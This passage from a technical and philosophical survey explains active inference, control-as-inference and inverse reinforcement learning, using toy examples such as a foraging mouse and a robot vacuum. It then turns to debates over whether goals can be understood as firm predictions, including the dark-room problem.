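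*Variational free energy* measures how badly a probability distribution fits some positive function, which Gottwald and Braun call the reference. Minimising it gives the reference rescaled to add up to 1. If the reference is 0.368 and 0.135, rescaling gives 0.73 again. Either kind of free energy can always be converted into the other, since any reference can be written as an exponential. But the first kind starts from a cost that somebody has specified or measured, while variational free energy takes the reference as given, and minimising it can't tell us whether the reference was sensible.

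In active inference, the reference has to combine a model of the world with a distribution over desired outcomes, and Gottwald and Braun found two ways of doing this in the literature. One is to multiply the desired distribution directly into the model, as in the mouse's wishful calculation. They show that this is a special case of control-as-inference in which an outcome's probability of success is its desired probability. This is awkward for the claim that control-as-inference is the framework with accurate perception. That claim holds only if the modeller keeps the dynamics fixed, as Millidge and colleagues assumed at the start.

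The more popular way, which uses expected free energy, leaves the predictions alone and lets the preferences change only the probabilities of plans.

Gottwald and Braun object that this separation doesn't follow from minimising a single free energy. A plan's score depends on the agent's own predictions, so the reference changes while the agent is fitting its beliefs to it. The usual algorithms leave out this dependence when they update beliefs about states, so perception and action minimise two different quantities. In their grid-world simulations, including it could lead to very different behaviour. The objection matters most when the agent's beliefs are approximate. If the mouse can calculate exact beliefs for every plan, the unbiased beliefs also minimise the total. Otherwise the designer has to keep the preferences from biasing the beliefs, much as Levine did.

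### One target for perception and action

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, try to cover both frameworks with one objective and one distribution. (Friston is among the authors.) Let $x$ be the agent's inputs and $z$ everything else in the system, such as its beliefs and actions. The agent minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\phi(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)\big)$$

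Here $p_\phi$ is the actual distribution, parts of which the agent can change, and $\tau$ is a *target distribution*, which serves as both the agent's model and its preferences. The agent can't change past inputs, so for those it can only adjust its beliefs, and this reduces to ordinary variational inference. It can influence future inputs through its actions.

The choice of target then determines the method. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the target is the product of the exponential of the reward, a prior over actions, and the true dynamics of the environment. Because the dynamics are in both distributions, they cancel, and the objective encourages randomness only in the agent's actions. If the target leaves out the dynamics, the objective also encourages varied inputs, and the agent aims to see each input in proportion to the exponential of its reward. If the inputs in the target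 depend on hidden states or unknown parameters, the objective also includes an information gain. On this account, the information gain that Millidge and colleagues found only in active inference comes from these dependencies.

*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) relates this objective, a joint divergence, to the divergence between actual and preferred inputs alone. The joint divergence is never smaller, so lowering it is a reasonable way to bring the inputs closer to the preferred ones. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) also proposes one divergence for both perception and action. For perception it coincides with variational free energy, but for action it differs from expected free energy.

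Hafner and colleagues claim that their agent matches its preferred inputs, whereas an active inference agent only maximises their probability. Gottwald and Braun describe the popular version of active inference as matching too when ambiguity is low. The mouse example shows why both descriptions are partly right. Suppose a feeder drops seed at random nine times in ten. The mouse expects food there as often as in the barn, so the feeder also has a risk of 0. But the mouse's uncertainty about the barn concerns a fact it will discover, while its uncertainty about the feeder is pure chance, which counts as ambiguity. The feeder therefore scores 0.33, the barn 0 and the bird table 0.11. An active inference agent matches its preferences when it can resolve its uncertainty, and otherwise seeks the most preferred outcome.

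Hafner and colleagues present no experiments, and they acknowledge that their objective can describe any system that has settled down, if we take its actual behaviour as the target. Their unification is therefore useful for comparing methods, but it is weak evidence that agents store goals and beliefs together. Their treatment of tasks also separates the two again. To give the agent a particular job, they multiply the target by a factor $\exp(r(x))$, which changes the inputs the agent prefers without affecting the hidden variables in its model. The factor depends only on the input, so it cancels once the agent has seen that input, as the mouse's liking for the smell of grain did.

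## Can a utility function be read back out of the probabilities?

In both frameworks, the modeller can turn a goal into probabilities by taking an exponential, so the obvious way to recover the goal is to take a logarithm. In control-as-inference, the reward is the logarithm of the probability of success. In active inference, the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its preferred probability:

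$$r(s,a)=\ln p(O=1\mid s,a),\qquad U(o)=\ln p(o\mid C)$$

The mouse's preferences of 0.9 for food and 0.1 for no food become utilities of −0.11 and −2.30.

### What the logarithm recovers

The gap between those two utilities is 2.20. Utilities of 2.20 and 0 give the same preferred probabilities as utilities of 102.20 and 100, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. As with rewards, the missing constant matters only if plans can differ in length, for example because the agent can choose when to stop. A log preference is never above zero, so a mouse that added up its log preferences day by day would get the highest total by stopping at once, even if it had food every day.

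The utilities also depend on how the designer lists the outcomes. Suppose the designer splits food into grain and berries. If food keeps its total probability of 0.9, each kind gets 0.45, and the utility gap between grain and no food shrinks to 1.50. If the gap instead stays at 2.20, the total probability of food rises to 0.95. In expected utility theory, splitting an outcome into two equally good ones changes nothing.

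The size of the rewards is also lost. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define preferences from a reward function $R$ by

$$p(o\mid C)\propto\exp\big(\beta R(o)\big)$$

where $\beta$, an inverse temperature, measures how strongly the reward motivates the agent. A reward of 1 for food and 0 for no food gives preferences of 0.73 and 0.27 when $\beta$ is 1, and 0.9 and 0.1 when $\beta$ is 2.2. But a reward of 2.2 for food with a $\beta$ of 1 also gives 0.9 and 0.1. The preferences determine only the product of the two.

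An outcome with a preferred probability of 0 has a utility of minus infinity. If the mouse's preferred probability of meeting an owl is 0, a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of meeting one is as bad as a plan with an even chance, since both have an expected utility of minus infinity. Standard expected utility theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes that any disaster is acceptable at some small enough nonzero probability. The designer could give the owl a tiny preferred probability instead, but one in a million corresponds to a utility of only −13.8. A utility of −1,000 corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-434}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to 0.

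The same happens in control-as-inference. The cross-entropy method gives any plan below its threshold a success probability of 0, and so a reward of minus infinity, however narrowly the plan missed.

### Matching and maximising

Even with the constant and the temperature settled, the recovered utilities don't always predict what an active inference agent will do. The mouse preferred the barn, with a 0.9 chance of food, to the bird table, where food was certain, although its utilities favour the bird table. The risk term differs from the expected log preference by the entropy of the outcomes the mouse predicts:

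$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(o\mid u)\,\|\,p(o\mid C)\big)=-E_{q(o\mid u)}\big[\ln p(o\mid C)\big]-H\big(q(o\mid u)\big)$$

| Chance of food | Expected log preference (higher is better) | Entropy of the outcomes | Risk (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | −0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0 | −2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

No other choice of utilities for food and no food would reproduce the last column. Expected utility always places a gamble between its best and worst prizes, but the risk term ranks a 0.9 chance of food above both certain food and certain hunger. The risk term is best when the probability of food matches the preferred probability, rather than when food is as likely as possible.

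Whether the gamble also gets the better full score can depend on how the designer describes it. The feeder that drops seed at random nine times in ten scored worse than the bird table because its randomness counted as ambiguity. That calculation treats "at the feeder" as a single state with two possible observations, which puts the randomness in matrix A. If "seed in the feeder" and "empty feeder" are separate states, the randomness is in matrix B, there is no ambiguity, and the feeder scores 0, which beats the bird table. The mouse's odds and preferences are the same in both versions, and so is its expected log preference of −0.33, so the designer's choice wouldn't affect an expected utility maximiser.

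### When an active inference agent maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues, who include Friston, asked when the two kinds of agent choose the same actions. A larger $\beta$ helps them agree, because it multiplies the reward but not the entropy. Suppose the reward is 1 for food and 0 for no food. A 0.9 chance of food then has an expected reward 0.1 lower than certain food. This lowers the mouse's score by $0.1\beta$, while the entropy raises it by 0.325, so the mouse prefers certain food once $\beta$ is above 3.25. For a 0.999 chance, $\beta$ has to be above 7.9.

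No single value of $\beta$ is high enough for every gamble, but Da Costa and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ grows without limit, any plan that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several plans tie on reward, the agent picks the one that leaves its future states most varied.

In this proof, Da Costa and colleagues find the best plan for each $\beta$ and then let $\beta$ grow, so a mouse that can reach at most crumbs still prefers them to nothing. If they took the limit first, the preference distribution would give all its probability to the best states, and the mouse would have no reason to prefer crumbs to nothing.

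The agent also has to plan in the right way. The standard method scores fixed sequences of actions, which can't respond to what the agent sees on the way, as in the example of the lamp and the two doors. Da Costa and colleagues show that this method is guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent plans a single step ahead.

A newer method, *sophisticated inference*, scores each action by assuming that the agent will choose its later actions by the same rule after seeing where it ends up. With the two doors, such an agent would follow the lamp. In the same limit of large $\beta$, this method maximises reward over any finite number of steps, because it works backwards from the last decision as the ordinary Bellman equation does.

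These proofs assume that the agent knows the dynamics and the reward, and that its inference is exact if it can't see its state directly. The published version of sophisticated inference generally uses approximations. Da Costa and colleagues still expect it to do far better than the standard method on most reward tasks, but they don't test this.

### Rewards from behaviour

The designer of an active inference agent can look up its preferences. An outside observer sees only its behaviour, and inferring the reward from that is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The behaviour of an agent that always takes the best action reveals very little about its reward. For example, a constant reward makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

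A maximum-entropy agent reveals more, since it takes better actions more often. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much. Their observer knows the dynamics, the discount $\gamma$, the temperature $\alpha$ and the agent's exact policy, and lacks only the reward. Even so, the observer can choose any number $v(s)$ for the value of each state, and the reward

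$$r(s,a)=\alpha\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

will produce the policy the observer saw. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and this leaves one number per state undetermined.

Suppose a robot vacuum moves between the hall and the kitchen, and at each step it stays or crosses over with equal probability. The discount is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. Both of these reward functions explain its behaviour perfectly:

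| Action | Indifferent vacuum | Vacuum that likes leaving the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | −9 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 10 |

With the rewards on the right, being in the kitchen is worth 10 more than being in the hall. From one step away, this difference is worth 9, and the penalty for entering exactly cancels it.

If the discount changes to 0.5, the indifferent vacuum still moves at random. For the other vacuum, the kitchen's advantage is now worth 5 from one step away, but the penalty for entering is still 9. It enters the kitchen 1.8 per cent of the time and, once there, leaves 98 per cent of the time. An observer who saw its behaviour at both discounts could tell the two reward functions apart.

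Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general. An agent's action probabilities under two different discounts, or two sets of dynamics, determine its reward up to an added constant, provided that the two differ in the right way. An experimenter can't easily change an agent's discount, but could change the risk that an action ends the run, which has the same effect.

The observer's method also requires the agent to keep the same reward in both settings. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe rewards in reinforcement learning as part of the environment, whereas an active inference agent would pursue its own preferences anywhere. The method needs an agent that keeps its preferences when the environment changes, whichever framework describes it.

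Changing the environment doesn't always help. The rewards of −9, 1 and 10 are an example of *reward shaping*, which adds rewards that cancel out over time and so leaves behaviour unchanged. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments can't identify the reward if shaping it differently for each can produce the same altered reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test. The two policies provide linear equations for the value of each state in each environment, and the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the equations leave just one degree of freedom.

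An assumption about the goal can also replace a second environment. If the observer assumes that the vacuum's reward depends only on which room it is in, the random behaviour can only mean that the two rooms are equally rewarding. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which this assumption is enough.

They also warn that when the equations only just have a unique solution, small errors in the estimated policy can cause large errors in the reward. The observer has to know the temperature, because doubling it along with every reward leaves the policy unchanged in every environment. Any number of experiments of this kind could not resolve that ambiguity.

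### When the agent may have false beliefs

Cao and colleagues' agent plans with the true dynamics, and their observer knows this. An observer who doesn't know what the agent believes has a harder problem. Suppose a maximum-entropy agent can take a safe option with a reward of −1 or a gamble that gives 0 if it wins, and it picks each half the time. The gamble must then also be worth −1 to the agent. The agent might think it has a 50% chance of winning and that losing is worth −2, or that it has a 90% chance of winning and losing is worth −10. Statistics has a similar trade-off between the prior and the loss function.

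Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate an expert's reward and its beliefs about the dynamics together. They point out that without a constraint on the estimates, an observer cannot tell a truly high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs. They constrain the estimates with a prior that favours accurate beliefs. The prior adds to the observer's score the log probability that the expert's estimated beliefs assign to what really happened, weighted by how accurate the observer assumes the expert to be.

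Suppose the gamble pays off half the time. Attributing a belief of nine in ten to the agent then adds an average penalty of 0.51 times the weight for each gamble the observer sees. The two explanations tie if the weight is zero, but with any positive weight the observer eventually concludes that the agent has accurate beliefs and doesn't much mind losing. The observer would reach the same conclusion about an agent that really was overconfident, because its choices would be the same. Wei and colleagues say only that the prior relieves the problem "to some extent".

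They preferred a large weight because the estimation then tends to assume the worst about situations that the expert's data doesn't cover, which makes the learned policy more robust. They report that, on simulated robot tasks, their algorithms beat the best earlier methods of learning from a fixed set of recordings. This is good evidence that the policies work, but a policy can work well even if its designers have misread what the expert wanted and believed.

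Researchers have worked on estimating rewards and dynamics jointly since at least *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016). *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) tests this more directly. It reports that its method recovered both the reward and the dynamics assumed by a simulated agent for which both were known. So joint estimation can succeed when the agent chooses the best action given its beliefs, as the method assumes.

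More varied choices would help too. If the gambler also had to choose between the safe option and a certain loss, the observer could work out how much the gambler minds losing, and then what odds it must believe. This again relies on the agent reasoning the way the observer assumes it does.

### When the agent may reason badly

People are often forgetful or impulsive, and they make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer about an agent without knowing how well it reasons. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the agent's biases. The observer knows the environment and the agent's complete policy, and has to infer the reward function and the planner from them.

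Any reward function is consistent with any behaviour, because there is always some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A chess player who usually loses may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well, and watching the player in more tournaments won't show which. This is a worse problem than the one Cao and colleagues solved, because their method of observing the agent in a second environment only helps if the observer knows how the agent plans.

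The usual response when many theories fit the data is to choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function, and they argue that it doesn't help. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to produce the agent's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than a bare description of that behaviour. Three absurd pairs come close to this limit:

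- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that seeks the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else

A sensible account of an agent's goals and biases takes a longer program than any of these. Reversing both the reward and the planner in that account gives another that fits equally well and is only slightly longer. So an observer who prefers simpler accounts can't even tell whether the agent likes or hates what it is getting.

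The argument depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct account is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, though "reasonable" has no settled definition.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about rewards or planners that can't come from the behaviour itself. They compare this to Hume's point that one can't derive an ought from an is. The need for assumptions doesn't make all accounts of the behaviour equally believable. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people already share such assumptions.

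The first absurd pair is also less absurd than it looks, because it correctly describes Ruth, who follows her friend's card whatever she wants. It is wrong about most people because of how they produce their behaviour, which can't be determined from the behaviour alone.

### Preferences from an expert's recordings

Designers of active inference agents often need a preference distribution for a task but have only recordings of an expert doing it. A common choice is a bell curve centred on the goal and kept the same at every step. This works badly for the car in the valley, which has to reverse away from its goal to gain speed.

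In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) train a neural network to predict an expert's next observation from the current one. They use its predictions as the agent's preferences, so what the agent prefers to observe next depends on its current observation. They also show that expected free energy satisfies an equation much like the Bellman equation, with a reward at each step equal to the log preference for the next observation plus a term for information gain. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can therefore learn from this reward.

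They tested the method on the car, on balancing a pole on a cart and on swinging up a two-link arm. They ran each experiment 50 times and learned the preferences from 5,000 pairs of successive observations. On the car, the agent with a fixed bell curve learned very little, and the agent with learned preferences did much better. The advantage of learned preferences was smaller on the pole. They didn't test a bell-curve agent on the arm because its goal was too hard to express as a bell curve. The information-gain term made no significant difference on any of the tasks.

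Shin and colleagues also compared their method with two others. Their method did better than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the car and the pole, and needed far fewer attempts. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, did about as well on the car and better on the pole, without any practice in the environment. Shin and colleagues say the tasks were fairly simple and training was unstable.

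They also claim that their reward solves the problem of inverse reinforcement learning having too many solutions. The method gives a single answer by picking one of the many. If every action leads to a different and certain observation, the log probability of the expert's next observation equals the log probability of the expert's action. This is Cao and colleagues' formula with a temperature of 1 and every $v(s)$ set to zero. Given recordings of the vacuum that crosses between rooms at random, the method would yield a reward function under which the vacuum is indifferent, even if it was really losing 9 when it entered the kitchen and gaining 10 when it left.

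Like the intermediate goals on the grid, the learned preferences include facts about the task. With a stronger engine, the expert could drive straight to the goal, but an agent with the old preferences would still want to reverse first.

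## What makes an expectation a goal rather than a belief?

The mouse that smelled grain assigns a probability of 0.9 to grain being in the barn, and its preferred probability of finding food is also 0.9. If it finds the barn empty, the first number should drop to zero and the second should stay the same. Since the two numbers are equal, the difference has to come from how the mouse uses them.

### Direction of fit

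The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew this distinction in *Intention* (1957) with the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists might match word for word. But if the shopper's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and changing the list won't correct it. If the detective's list has butter on it when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the list, and changing the word corrects it.

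Beliefs and desires differ in their *direction of fit*, a distinction for which philosophers often cite John Searle's *Intentionality* (1983). Junker and colleagues state it as a rule about whether one ought to change the state of mind or the world when the two disagree. Because the rule is about what one ought to change, a man who refuses to accept his bank statement still has a belief about his balance, even though he won't revise it. The psychologists Yon, Heyes and Press give a biological version in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), where an animal benefits from adjusting its beliefs to the world and from the world coming to match its desires.

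### Expectations that are too firm to revise

Philosophers usually discuss active inference as part of *predictive processing*, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses and tries to reduce the mismatch, or *prediction error*. It can do this by revising the prediction or by acting to make the prediction come true. On one influential proposal, which it does depends on the prediction's *precision*, the inverse of a distribution's variance, and a goal is an expectation whose precision is too high for the brain to revise it.

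Suppose a hill walker expects her body temperature to be 37 degrees, and the signals from her body indicate 35. Her best estimate is an average, weighted by precision:

$$\mu=\frac{\pi_p\times37+\pi_s\times35}{\pi_p+\pi_s}$$

Here $\pi_p$ is the precision of the expectation and $\pi_s$ the precision of the signal. With equal precisions, the estimate is 36. If the expectation is 99 times more precise, the estimate is 36.98, so she has hardly changed her mind. Leaving out terms that don't depend on the temperatures, her variational free energy is

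$$F=\tfrac12\,\pi_p(\mu-37)^2+\tfrac12\,\pi_s(35-\mu)^2$$

| | $\pi_p$ | $\pi_s$ | Estimate | $F$ before revising | $F$ after revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision | 1 | 1 | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| Firm expectation | 99 | 1 | 36.98 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Distrusted signal | 1 | 1/99 | 36.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Revising the estimate removes half of the free energy when the precisions are equal, but only one per cent when the expectation is firm. The other 99 per cent will go only if the signal rises to 37, so she has to shiver, put on a coat or get off the hill. Acting would also help when the precisions are equal, but only half of the free energy would be left to remove.

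The last row shows that a high ratio of the two precisions isn't enough to make an expectation work as a goal. The walker's estimate depends only on that ratio, so she could also arrive at 36.98 by treating the signals from her body as noise. The mismatch would then get almost no weight, and she would have very little reason to shiver. She has to give the mismatch substantial weight and still keep her estimate close to the temperature she expects.

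Enough contrary evidence will also change a firm expectation. If the walker treated each new signal of 35 as fresh evidence about a constant temperature, her estimate would be 36 after 99 signals and about 35.2 after a thousand. So the theory needs an expectation that the agent keeps renewing, or one so precise that no realistic amount of evidence will shift it.

An expectation of this kind that favours the agent, such as a full stomach or a body temperature of 37°C, is an *optimistic prior*. The theory explains ordinary movement in a similar way. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the signals it would receive from the muscles and joints if the arm were already up, and reflexes then raise the arm, which removes the prediction error.

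Junker and colleagues cite Miller Tate (2021) for a theory of motivation based on unrevisable predictions. The argument for it is that a theory of motivation should explain how a state of mind starts, guides and controls an action, and that unrevisable predictions can do all three. On this account, when someone reaches for a cup of coffee, the prediction that she is holding the cup starts the reach, because she can't revise it and can remove the error only by moving. The prediction also guides the reach, because each path her arm could take feels different, and a precise enough prediction of the feeling picks out one path. She controls the reach by combining this firm prediction about her arm with much looser predictions about what she will see. If someone nudges the cup, what she sees corrects the loose predictions and her arm follows.

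This doesn't make choosing a movement easier overall, because the brain still has to learn which sensations go with which results. But it can spread that work over years of practice instead of doing it all during the reach.

### The dark room

If an agent acts only to reduce prediction error, it should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because its prediction of darkness would always be right. The *dark-room problem* is to explain why animals don't do this if their brains work by reducing prediction error.

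Suppose the mouse's nest is pitch dark and never has any food. The mouse can stay there or go to the barn, which has grain with probability 0.9. Its choice depends on how it scores the two plans. Lower scores are better, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities as before.

| What the score measures | Stay in the nest | Go to the barn | Probability of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| How unpredictable its observations will be | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
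| Expected free energy, with no preference about food | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Expected free energy, preferring food 0.9 to 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 | 0.91 |

A mouse that values only predictability tends to stay at home. One with no preference about food tends to go to the barn, because it would learn whether there is any grain. The uncertainty about the barn contributes 0.33 nats in both rows, but it counts against going in the first and in favour of going in the second. Once the mouse knew what was in the barn, curiosity would give it no reason to go back. A preference for food gives it a much stronger and lasting reason to go.

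Defenders of optimistic priors reply that a real mouse doesn't expect to sit in the dark with an empty stomach. As it gets hungrier, its firm expectation of a full stomach produces more prediction error, which it can remove only by going out to eat. The psychologists Sun and Firestone objected that the room could have a feeding drip and a thermostat. Even if the room met all of a person's bodily expectations, the person would presumably still want to leave. Defenders can add firm expectations of seeing friends or going for walks, but then the theory needs a new expectation for almost everything people want.

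The philosopher Colin Klein argues in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that attempts to solve the problem using only prediction either fail to fit the evidence or require too much computation. The free-energy principle is the much broader claim that any system that persists can be described as minimising free energy. Klein allows that it might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real systems.

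Two years later, Klein's short unpublished note *Predictive Processing* (2020) raised a problem about speed. In the standard form of the theory, higher levels of the brain receive only the error in their predictions. Suppose someone opens the front door and sees an elephant. If the error signal only tells the brain that it was wrong, the brain has to keep guessing, which takes too long for an animal facing a lion. If the signal contains enough detail to identify the elephant straight away, the brain could have sent a description of the elephant instead, without predicting anything. Klein accepts that signalling errors works well for some narrower jobs, such as controlling movement, so the argument is against building all of motivation this way, not against prediction in general.

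How well a defender can answer the dark-room problem also depends on how much the theory is meant to cover. According to *The Problems with Prediction*, a theory with the widest scope has many ways to specify which surroundings an organism expects, but it has more trouble explaining how organisms without anything like a mind make predictions. A narrower theory has other difficulties. *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* treats the simplest version of the problem as solved but leaves open whether human motives are really predictions or whether a theory of the mind also needs value and desire.

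### One kind of state or two?

The philosopher Andy Clark argues that motives are predictions. In *Beyond desire?*, Clark (2020) describes desires as webs of prior beliefs that shape an agent's predictions, some of which can bring about action. A single construct therefore serves as both belief and desire. As Junker and colleagues explain his view, someone who wants coffee predicts, contrary to fact, that she is already drinking it, and she removes the resulting error by making coffee. The more precise the prediction, the stronger the desire. The view's main attraction is that if predictions already explain perception and movement, the theory doesn't need a separate store of desires.

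Dewhurst, in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, considers the idea that a single *action-oriented prediction* could stand in for both beliefs and desires. He notes that Clark compares such states to what the philosopher Ruth Millikan called "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which both describe a situation and direct action. A parent who tells a child "We wash our hands before dinner" does both. Dewhurst points out that on this account a prediction causes the action and the desire looks more like a by-product, whereas people ordinarily think that wanting something causes them to act. He would rather revise the everyday concept of desire than give it up.

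Against this, Yon and colleagues argue that one state can't be both a belief and a goal at once. To pick up a mug, someone whose hand is by her side has to represent both where her hand is and where she wants it to be. If a single prediction plays both roles, it has to be false for the movement to start. According to the theory, the brain turns down the precision of incoming signals until the movement is complete, so that they don't correct the false prediction. But people notice when something disturbs a reach and correct it on the way, which they couldn't do if they had stopped monitoring the movement.

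Miller Tate's split between firm and loose predictions answers this well. The brain can weaken the signals from the arm and still pay close attention to what the eyes see, which would allow the corrections. However, it divides the agent's predictions into some that resist the evidence and direct the movement, and others that follow the evidence and inform the movement. Even if both groups are predictions, this is close to the functional separation that the single-state view was supposed to make unnecessary.

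Yon and colleagues also offer evidence from psychiatry. People with a drug addiction can expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel a strong compulsion to take it, and different mechanisms seem to produce the expectation and the compulsion. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel an urge to do things that they believe will have no effect. These cases are good evidence that people's motives don't always match their beliefs, but weaker evidence that motives aren't predictions. Clark could say that an addict has one prediction about how the drug will feel and a much firmer one about taking it.

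Klein's more recent objection, in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), is about learning and builds on David Lewis's idea that any values can go with any degrees of belief. According to Junker and colleagues, he argues that a prediction must resist revision to drive action, but must be open to revision if the agent is to learn that something is no longer worth having. For example, an agent that predicts "When I am thirsty, I drink water" should give this prediction up if it learns that its water is contaminated. But if ordinary evidence could change the prediction, so could a shortage of water. Suppose the prediction is based on 100 remembered occasions of thirst, and the agent drank on 98 of them. After 100 more occasions in a desert without water, it would expect to drink only 49 per cent of the time. If its predictions drive its actions, its motivation to find water would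 have halved when it needed water most.

The agent could instead have a long conditional prediction, such as "When I am thirsty, I drink water, unless the water is contaminated". But this prediction would need a clause for every situation in which the agent should stop wanting something, and Junker and colleagues find it highly implausible that animals come with predictions this complex. An agent with separate desires can start to prefer bottled water without changing its other beliefs.

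The tap water example is less of a problem for Clark than it looks. When an agent that firmly expects to stay healthy learns that the tap water causes illness, it has a reason to buy bottled water without any change in its basic goals. Decision theorists would likewise treat this as new information about the effects of drinking the water. Klein's argument is stronger when an agent's basic goals change, as when someone stops liking a food she used to love without learning anything new about it.

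The theory must also explain what sets the precision of an agent's predictions. Junker and colleagues point out that if the agent adjusts precision to suit its purposes, the theory reintroduces desire and explains the agent by putting a smaller agent inside it. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) try to solve this problem in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*. They argue that some predictions, which they call "first priors", have priority over the others, and that feelings help to shift precision between predictions as the situation changes. This removes the inner agent but makes the theory somewhat less simple, because it adds feelings, through which the agent senses what matters to it.

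### Optimistic priors and preferred outcomes

Junker and colleagues think that much of this dispute comes from treating two theories as one. In *optimistic predictive processing*, firm and favourable expectations drive action directly, as with the walker's temperature. In *preference predictive processing*, which they date to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues, an agent chooses between plans by comparing their expected free energy, as in the mouse example with four matrices. Clark's account of desire belongs to the optimistic theory.

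An optimistic agent has to be systematically wrong about the world. It expects food, warmth and water everywhere, even in places that have none, because those expectations make it look for them. Junker and colleagues give the example of a 2009 simulation by Friston and colleagues, in which the agent first watched the correct sequence of events without being able to intervene. It was then able to act, and it made its observations match the sequence it had learned. The agent got its goal by learning what normally happens in a world that the designers had arranged to go well.

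Their agent that prefers red but lives in a blue world shows the difference more clearly. It stores what it learns about the colours in matrix A and its preference in matrix C. Suppose it starts by expecting red and blue equally, with a prior worth one imagined sighting of each, and gives red a preferred probability of 0.9. Two other agents, by comparison, would each use a single expectation of red, also 0.9, as both belief and goal. One can revise that expectation, which is worth 100 imagined sightings, and the other can't.

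| Sightings, all blue | Separate stores: expects red | Separate stores: prefers red | Single store, revisable | Single store, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 800 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The agent with separate stores learns that its world is blue and still prefers red, so it would have a good reason to go through a red door if one appeared. The revisable single-store agent also learns that the world is blue, but it loses its goal and ends up acting to keep things blue. The fixed agent keeps its goal but learns nothing. It expects to see red behind every door with the same probability, so it has no reason to choose the one that leads to red. To choose sensibly, it would need a record of what is behind each door that it could revise when it looked, and that record would be a separate store of beliefs.

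Junker and colleagues conclude that such an agent has desires as well as beliefs, but this depends on the agent updating its preferences separately from its beliefs, or not updating them at all. If the red-loving agent learned its preferences from whatever it observed most often, it would learn to love blue, and having two matrices would make little difference.

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer reached a similar conclusion from the psychological side in 2022. The mathematics of active inference may refer only to probabilities, but Smith and colleagues argue, according to Junker and colleagues, that some of the terms in expected free energy play the role that desire plays in everyday psychology. In the dark-room table, the last two rows differed only in the mouse's preferences, and that difference raised its probability of leaving from 0.58 to 0.91. It is natural to say that one mouse wants food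 and the other doesn't. This shows that the theory is compatible with desires, but not that a predicting agent must have them. Junker and colleagues go further by asking what an agent would need in order to learn new values.

The preference theory can also describe conflicts that are awkward for the optimistic theory. Under the optimistic theory, a dieter has to predict stubbornly that she won't eat the cake. Under the preference theory, she can correctly predict that eating the cake would satisfy one of her preferences and still choose the salad, because the plan of keeping to her diet has more precision. People certainly seem able to turn down something they know they would enjoy.

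Junker and colleagues' argument about ties is less convincing. They imagine a donkey halfway between two equally attractive bales of hay. An optimistic agent has two equally precise predictions, one for each bale, and nothing in the theory favours either. Some philosophers think that people break such ties by forming an intention, a commitment to one option that is neither a belief nor a desire. Junker and colleagues deny that random noise in the brain could break the tie, because the options would then no longer be equal. But a donkey can pick at random between equal bales, as the mouse does when two plans have the same score. Expected utility theory also favours neither bale, even though it keeps goals and beliefs apart, so the tie is not a special problem for theories that combine them.

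### Is firmness enough?

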